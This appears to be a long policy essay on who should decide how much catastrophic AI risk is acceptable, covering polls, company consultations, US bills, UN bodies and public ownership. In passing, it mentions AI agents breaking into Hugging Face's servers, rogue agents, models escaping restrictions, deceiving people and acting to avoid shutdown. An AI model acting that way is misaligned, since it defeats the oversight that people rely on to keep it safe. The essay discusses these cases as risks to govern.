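Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science for years, even though its own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues showed in 2023. AI executives have been far more open about catastrophic risk than oil executives were, but Exxon's example still shows that knowing the most about a danger doesn't make a company the best judge of how much of it others should bear.

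The climate record is also discouraging for democracies. The most successful part, cheap solar power, depended on finding a safer product that people wanted to buy, and AI may never have one. The gap Bättig and Bernauer found between commitments and emissions could easily reappear in AI laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks. Counting those frameworks would measure only commitments, as counting climate pledges does. A better measure would be how often models escape their restrictions and whether anyone stops them.

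The hardest problem is acting quickly enough. Even the ozone treaty took effect more than three and a half years after the ozone hole was discovered, and Christiano thinks there may be less time than that to deal with AI risk. But American regulators banned most CFC sprays nine years before the treaty was signed. The United States could act first again, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

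## What does the public want, and can it judge AI risk well?

The United States could regulate the leading AI companies without waiting for a treaty, so the opinions of American voters matter more than those of voters in most other countries. A majority want AI to develop more slowly. It is less clear how much they would give up to slow it down, or whether they would answer the same way after studying the problem.

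### Slower, by how much?

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

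Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in almost the same week, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38% were "very" concerned. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves. Much of the public's fear is therefore about misuse, which is only part of catastrophic AI risk.

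Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. In total, 77% wanted slower development, compared with 64% in the Associated Press poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll, in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. These polls put different questions to somewhat different groups, and Quinnipiac tied the option of stopping to a safety check, which may have made caution sound more attractive. The polls don't give a precise measure of public opinion, but even the lowest figure is far above the 8% who want AI to go faster.

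The public's wish for caution also predates the Hugging Face break-in. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, while only 12% wanted less.

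Few people want to end AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow it down but not stop it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A worldwide vote might therefore favour faster development than a vote in the United States would.

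### Whom do people trust with the risk?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle point out in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that researchers have asked far less often whom people would trust to oversee AI. In an early attempt, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and asked who should manage risks from advanced AI. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies. More than half of each group chose a single answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations.

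The experts' figure is rough, because only 120 of the 8,000 people the researchers emailed agreed to take part. Still, the people closer to the industry trusted it less. The combined answer is harder to interpret, since it groups treaty bodies, which could bind OpenAI, with charities, which could not. Managing a risk is also different from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Someone might want Boeing to manage the safety of its aircraft but want a regulator to decide what counts as safe enough.

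Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the first three places, and technology companies came fourth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published the results, but polls by others point the same way. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

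Distrust of companies hasn't made people trust politicians. When the Associated Press and NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely explanation is that a Republican was president.

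Fear of AI is becoming more partisan too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed near 45%. If this continues, many voters may take their view of AI risk from their party, as many Americans do with climate change.

Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. That is understandable, but somebody still has to appoint those experts, pay them and give them power over the companies.

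### What a poll cannot measure

Support for caution stays high when a poll question mentions that it could slow AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an earlier Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if progress was slower, and 9% preferred faster development.

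But "slower" is a vague sacrifice, and nobody has to make it to answer a survey. A harder question would be whether someone with a sick parent would accept a five-year delay in a cure to halve a 2% risk of extinction. None of these questions covers such a trade-off, or the highest probability of catastrophe that people would tolerate. So we know that most Americans want less risk than they think they face now, but not how much risk they would accept.

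People also want things that conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proved the technology safe. At least a third of respondents must have supported both, although a government can't do both at once. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier research, also finds that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views.

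A Bryson Gillette survey suggests that people who know more about AI are more cautious about it. It tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having followed the alarming news.

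By contrast, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group the pollsters listed. They may understand the technology better than other people do, or they may be defending their jobs, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distort people's judgement?

The polls of September 2026 came two months after the break-in and during a run of further incidents, so respondents may have been more anxious than usual. Critics such as Kayser-Bril worry that talk of extinction makes the harms AI already causes seem small.

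Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its present effects on society, such as biased decisions, or about its possible benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were considerably more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

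Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result to support its claim that one worry about AI seldom displaces another.

This is good evidence against Kayser-Bril's charge as it applies to ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about parliaments, where time is scarcer. A committee that spends a year on extinction risk has less time for facial recognition, even if every member cares about both. Reading a few headlines during a survey also differs from being exposed to years of news coverage.

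The experiments confirm that headlines can change how much people fear a catastrophe. If a government set its limit on AI risk by polling the public in the week after an accident, the limit would probably be stricter than one set a month earlier. This is a reason to give people time and evidence before asking them, and three AI companies have tried ways to do so.

### The companies' own consultations

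In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose principles or vote on other people's, and they produced roughly 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles that guides a model's training. It then trained one model on this list and another on its own. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model trained on the public's list gave less biased answers in some areas.

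This was closer to a well-designed poll than a deliberation, since participants voted on one another's ideas without discussing them. Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

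OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype for collecting the public's views on how AI should behave. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. In 2025 OpenAI revised parts of its published rules for model behaviour after surveying more than 1,000 people around the world, but the company decided which of their views to adopt.

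Meta went furthest towards real deliberation. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to have nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Meta held two more of these Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants discussing generative AI. People answered questions, read balanced background material, talked it over and answered again. In the 2023 forum, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Such a conditional answer is more useful to a designer than "too fast" or "too slow". But Meta, too, treated the results as advice.

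These trials show that large numbers of ordinary people can give usable answers to fairly technical questions. They provide much less evidence about how well people judge catastrophic risk, because no company asked whether it should train a more capable model or what chance of disaster would be too high. As Lazar and Pascal object, a company that consults the public still sets the agenda, so people could help write the rules for a chatbot's behaviour without having any say in whether its successor is too dangerous to build.

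### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Landemore would ask bigger questions of far more people. In an August 2026 essay, she proposes asking people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. She would prefer to start with several years of in-person assemblies but fears there may not be enough time, so her plan starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones as time allows.

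1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would put the questions to their users, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months. The results would show where regions disagree.
2. People from around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems running the meetings. They could correct or replace what the models had written.
3. Citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly. It could ratify the text, change it or start again.

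The outcome would be a kind of world constitution for AI. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She hopes that countries that refuse to take part would face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips.

The first step, asking the public, can be done quickly. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. So there would be time to ask the public even if a takeover came within three years, as Christiano fears.

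Landemore acknowledges weaknesses. The models that summarise the answers have built-in values. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. If one company's model wrote the draft, outsiders would also have no independent record to check it against. A debate among several models would leave a better record, but a few companies would still control all the models.

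She also accepts that people who answer through a chatbot may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected them. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect first draft, but it is less reassuring if someone might use the draft to justify an irreversible risk.

A consultation that reached people through chatbots would probably be biased in the companies' favour, because it would miss many of the strongest sceptics. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, 56% of adults thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or only after confirming that people could control it. Of this group, 30% had never used AI tools, while 40% of the much smaller group who favoured normal or rapid development used them every day.

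It is also odd to use OpenAI's product to ask people who should govern OpenAI. Landemore wants governments to pay for the later stages and commit to acting on the results, and the United Nations to ensure that the companies don't end up owning the process they began. Another safeguard would be to make the companies publish all the answers, with names removed, so that universities could produce their own summaries and compare them.

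Even a successful consultation would leave much undecided. Nearly everyone might agree that AI must never escape human control, but disagree about whether a 0.1% chance that it will is low enough to go ahead.

### Do experts judge the danger badly?

If the public's views are rough and changeable, one alternative is to rely on researchers who study human extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this small group is likely to misjudge the danger too. Both were then working in the field at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. The field is concentrated in those two cities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its funding.

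They say the field's unusual values shape claims that look factual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest level of technology that is physically possible. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new inventions would be a catastrophe. Few people outside the field are likely to agree. The definition also affects policy, since someone who thinks technological stagnation is a disaster will prefer making advanced AI safe to not building it.

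Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers did better than groups whose members were individually more accurate but thought alike. Landemore has used this work to argue that democracies should, on average, decide better than a wise few. Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to restrain extreme plans, because people rarely approve a policy that might kill them for the sake of a distant future. They recommend putting proposals for reducing these risks to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens.

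One reply is that the IPCC's authors are also highly educated and unrepresentative of the world's population, yet nobody would replace them with a citizens' assembly. This is a good answer to the claim that an unrepresentative group must be wrong, but Cremer and Kemp don't make that claim. They say that how common a view is doesn't tell us whether it is true. They also don't want to get rid of experts. The climate assemblies in France and Ireland heard from scientists before making their recommendations, and the IPCC leaves policy to governments.

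Critics add that majorities have often been terribly wrong. The first people to campaign against slavery were a small minority and would have lost a vote at the time. Majority support therefore doesn't prove that a decision is right. But those campaigners had to persuade others before they could change the law, whereas an AI company can act on a minority view without persuading anyone.

The argument from diversity is the weakest part of the case. It works only if people make different mistakes, as does a majority vote among developers. If most people share a false belief about how AI works, adding more voters will not correct it.

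Now that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival, it is much less plausible that a citizens' assembly would move money from AI safety to more familiar causes. Some defenders of the field feared this, and it was plausible in 2021, when Cremer and Kemp themselves thought the field was putting speculative dangers from AI ahead of better-documented ones such as climate change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters rated AI risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were more eager to slow development. More public control might therefore lead to more caution than the experts would choose.

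### Who should answer which question?

Cremer and Kemp's most useful proposal is to separate the question of how likely a disaster is, which experts can judge best, from the question of whether the risk is worth taking. This resembles Chauncey Starr's division of labour.

| Mostly a question of fact | Mostly a question of acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| How often does this model escape its restrictions? | How many escapes are too many? |
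| How far would a year's delay lower the danger? | How many patients' lives may the delay cost? |
| How accurate is the safety test? | Is it worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one? |

The last row shows how a choice about acceptable risk can look like a technical detail. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and engineers can make a safety test strict or lenient. The strict setting catches 95% of the dangerous models but blocks 30% of the safe ones. The lenient setting catches 80% of the dangerous ones and blocks 5% of the safe ones.

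| Setting | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 297 |
| Lenient | 2 | 49.5 |

*Average results for 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous.*

Compared with the lenient setting, the strict one stops an extra 1.5 dangerous models and blocks an extra 247.5 safe ones, or 165 safe models for each dangerous one. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but not whether it is acceptable. Most people would probably choose the lenient setting if "dangerous" means a wave of online fraud, and the strict one if it means human extinction. When a company chooses the setting by itself, it makes this judgment for everyone, perhaps without noticing.

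The division is not always clear. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared voters with experts, both groups thought that outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. They disagreed about how likely and how damaging the risks were overall. The researchers could not tell whether the voters were too worried or the experts were not worried enough, perhaps because some experts help create the risks. Voters would usually do well to follow the experts on likelihood, but this helps little when the experts disagree with one another.

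Democracies often hand power to experts, and independent central banks are a common example. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will achieve it. Voters don't need to understand monetary policy to have a say in its goal. The same division would suit AI in principle. The public's representatives would choose a limit on risk, and specialists would judge whether a model stays within it. But Britain publishes its inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when the Bank has missed its target. AI risk has no such figure, so voters would find it much harder to tell whether the specialists were doing their job.

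## Which decisions could be taken out of the firms' hands, and who would make them?

A country that governed AI risk as Britain governs inflation would need elected politicians to choose a limit and specialists with the power to enforce it. American law sets no such limit for frontier AI and gives no specialists the power to enforce one. Bills before Congress would create part of this arrangement. Other proposals would give decisions to international bodies, to publicly owned laboratories, or to groups of citizens whose conclusions a company has promised to follow. Anyone who takes over a decision from the companies has to answer the same questions the companies face now: where their authority comes from, whether they understand the technology, how fast they can act, and who gets no say.

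### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills with the same basic design. Under the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead prohibit superintelligence. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

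| Bill | Who would set the acceptable level of risk | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mostly the developers, because the bill has no binding federal safety standards | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator that decides which models to approve | The same regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal officials, through binding safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce |
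| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, which would allow no superintelligence at all | Congress, through the ban itself |

Only the ban would let elected legislators choose the level of risk themselves. They would accept no risk from superintelligence and give up whatever cures it might have found. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) argues that this would catch AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

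The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the other three. It would require models to meet federal standards before a company uses them internally or releases them, so it might have covered the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. Officials could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let officials forbid fully automated AI research. The limit on capability gains resembles the common rule that greatly lowers the risk in Gan's model of the race.

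But the Secretary of Commerce, a presidential appointee, would make the final decision on whether a model was too dangerous. This would be more accountable than leaving the decision to a company, since voters can remove the president. Congress would still not have stated how much risk is too much. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act came a little closer to setting that limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Jay Obernolte's office, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the draft defines. That phrase refers to how good a company's precautions must be, rather than how much danger may remain after them.

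The regulator's expertise will depend on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement will be weak if the agency lacks the capacity to carry it out. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year. The Food and Drug Administration spends 210 times as much on overseeing drugs.

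Congress can write an AI bill quickly but is slower to pass one. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*), took seven weeks to get from a discussion draft to a formal bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate was on its August recess until September 14, while reports of rogue agents kept arriving (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

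Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if the president signed it in January 2027. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, whom she identifies as a member of OpenAI's board, as warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, the most important part of the bill is the power to issue emergency halting orders, which the Secretary would receive almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes this as a targeted power for serious and immediate dangers.

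All four bills leave out everyone who can't vote in the United States. This matters more when Congress permits a model than when it restricts one. A halt protects a farmer in Malawi as much as one in Iowa, but if a model is permitted, Americans would receive most of the profits while people elsewhere bore most of the risk. A law could at least require officials to count foreign deaths the same as American ones and publish the result.

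### When a company writes the bill

A company that expects regulation has an incentive to help write it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

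The thresholds for harm are low, so the main restriction is that the danger must be imminent. A company may train a model for months before anyone knows whether it could escape, and once the danger is imminent, a halt may come too late. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, which is longer than OpenAI's agents needed to take over Hugging Face's servers.

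The laboratories could also pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Even then, an evaluator who fails a model may expect the company to hire somebody else next time. Banks paid the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to many of the mortgage bonds that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Under the SAFE AI Act the government would assign the testers, and a levy on all developers could pay for them.

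Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft contains the same proposals it has promoted to lawmakers since June. The company may well have put its commercial interests first, but it also has an honest reason to want the government's power to block models narrowly limited, because it has been in conflict with that government.

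### When the government is the danger

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) recounts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

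The Pentagon has a democratic argument. Nobody elected Amodei, as he says himself, and armies don't normally let suppliers decide how equipment is used. This argument is persuasive for uses that a legislature has approved, but much weaker for mass surveillance, because officials who can watch their critics may undermine the elections that give them their authority.

The dispute also shows how a government could misuse a power to block models. A president who wanted a company to drop its limits on military use could threaten to hold up its next release on safety grounds. Officials could also approve a dangerous model because its maker had been helpful. Outsiders would struggle to detect either abuse if the testing remained secret.

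There are already warning signs that politics could influence federal testing of AI models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies in September over how little they had disclosed about their tests of frontier models. Neither report proves that anyone changed a test result for political reasons, but reporting informally to the White House would make that easy.

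Anthropic's draft guards against such abuse by limiting the grounds for blocking a model, but this also limits the government when the danger is real. It would be better to let officials halt a model briefly on broad grounds, but require them to publish their reasons and have a court review the order within days. A company wrongly halted for a week would lose only some revenue.

### What may a majority decide?

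A democracy can also mistreat people by outvoting them, without any official abusing power. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley describes a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the whole town votes on every building, they will probably lose, because most voters think the mosque would teach a false religion. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy. Under the "pluralist" democracy he prefers, people with very different values share power without forcing one another to live the same way.

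Masley sees the homogenizing kind in some campaigns against AI. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, so the claim that nobody wants them is false. He thinks that even if half of the population hates chatbots, that is no reason to take them away from the people who like them. He also opposes voting on what chatbots should believe. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and Masley is glad that the leading models don't follow public opinion on this.

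This is a strong objection to part of Landemore's global consultation, which would ask people what AI should do as well as who should govern it. But it doesn't apply to catastrophic risk, which Masley accepts the public should control. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and he takes much the same view of risks to human survival that citizens never agreed to. A mosque does no physical harm to the Catholics who would rather not see it, but an AI that escaped human control could kill people who had never used it.

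But people can exaggerate such harms to get their way. Masley thinks this has happened with data centres, which he believes harm their neighbours about as much as other industries do. A public body should therefore have to produce evidence of danger before it restricts a model. The SAFE AI Act's tests could provide that evidence for a particular model. A ban on broad "precursor" traits would need much more evidence, because it could cover products that many voters dislike but nobody has shown to be dangerous.

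Masley's reasoning also supports protecting people who want less risk than the majority, because exposing someone to a risk of extinction harms them far more than refusing them a building permit. This is another reason to require a large majority before going ahead.

### Rules that take effect by themselves

Kornbluh thinks democracies can control AI only if they change how they regulate. Congress has usually passed vague laws and left independent agencies to interpret them. Industries learned to influence those agencies, and the agencies became slow. The Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most of these agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. An AI regulator set up as an independent agency might therefore lack independence from the president and be unable to defend its rules in court.

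Her remedy is to write specific duties into the law itself, with firm deadlines and default rules that apply if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by fixed dates, and if the agency missed a date, companies could no longer bury the waste that standard was meant to cover. This gave chemical companies a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

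The choice of default would matter just as much for AI. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If companies could keep releasing models after the agencies missed that deadline, they would gain from every delay and might encourage more. They would send their best engineers to help if, instead, they could release nothing above a certain capability until the standards existed. A president who opposed AI could exploit such a ban by stalling, so a court should be able to order the agencies to finish.

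Kornbluh also wants to let state attorneys general and citizens sue to enforce the rules, as citizens can under American environmental laws. An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest laboratories and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. It is harder for firms to capture several enforcers than one, and California could act if the federal government refused to.

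Her approach works best for duties that legislators can describe beforehand, such as keeping a working off switch, which a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require. It works less well for problems they don't foresee. For example, a detailed AI law passed in 2023 would probably not have mentioned agents that leave notes for one another on a shared server. Lawsuits are also slow, so citizens could use them to make an agency meet its deadline but not to stop a runaway model.

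### What the United Nations can do

An international body could give a say to people whose interests American law does not take into account. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country. It summarises research on AI's risks and benefits each year but does not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can set a limit on risk or block a model.

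The panel resembles the AI equivalent of the IPCC that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed in 2023, as Chatonsky did later. Such a panel could help a great deal with expert disagreement, because it would give governments a shared account of the evidence, not written by any company. But it would depend on the companies for much of its data, and its findings could be out of date within months.

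The General Assembly's claim to speak for humanity is limited because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many member governments don't hold free elections. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are based, can each veto them. The people with the least influence over AI would gain little influence through the UN unless both governments agreed to be bound by its decisions.

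Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They derive this duty by combining two rules. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, states should not postpone protective measures just because the science is uncertain, if delay might have irreversible consequences. Under human rights law, states must take active steps to protect people's lives. They note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, doesn't address the risk of extinction.

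Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, so a government could dispute that it has a duty to regulate AI. Climate law suggests what establishing such a duty would achieve. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal obligations to protect the climate, which include regulating private companies. The opinion helps campaigners who sue their governments, but it is not binding and can't force a coal mine to close. A duty to regulate AI would also leave open how much risk a state may allow, so a government could claim that a weak law was enough.

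### Would public ownership help?

If private companies have too much reason to take risks, a government could build AI itself. Lazar and Pascal want a public research programme that would work alongside the private laboratories. As a small example, Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in 2025, along with details of how they had trained it. Apertus is far less capable than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A public programme at the frontier would cost many billions of dollars, but the government would then have engineers who know how such models work and don't hope to be hired by the companies they test.

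A public laboratory might also add another competitor to the race, which makes a catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. It could avoid this by doing safety research and making useful tools without trying to build the most capable AI model, though the politicians who had paid for it might be tempted to show that it could win.

Nationalising the companies would end the race within one country and remove the shareholders' interest in speed, but it would not make the decisions democratic. The Manhattan Project belonged to the American government, yet most of Congress did not know what it was paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Wang's fear that nationalised AI would become a second nuclear weapon is partly a fear of that kind of secrecy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that the government might weaken the limits on surveillance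 if it owned Claude.

A government could instead take a small stake with special rights. Britain holds a "golden share" in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems that helps keep the company under British control. A similar share in a frontier AI developer could let the government veto the largest training runs and leave other decisions to the company. The share would cost little to hold, and the government could use the veto quickly. It would still need a public rule for when to use the veto, because otherwise the minister who held the share would be choosing the risk for everyone, as company executives do now.

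### Companies that agree to be bound

A company can give up some of its power without waiting for Congress. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six Democracy Levels, which measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. The paper's example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, while the table applies the levels to a standard for releasing dangerous models.

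| Level | Who decides on the release standard |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | A citizens' assembly gives advice, and the company interprets it. |
| 2 | The assembly writes the standard, which applies unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules fixed in advance. |
| 3 | The assembly's standard is binding, as long as it is lawful and technically possible. |
| 4 | A binding assembly meets automatically when, say, a model reaches a new level of capability. |
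| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such assemblies meet. |

Anthropic's 2023 consultation on its constitution was arguably at level 1, as were OpenAI's and Meta's consultations. Macron's promise to France's climate convention sounded like level 2 or higher, but his government treated many of the convention's proposals as advice.

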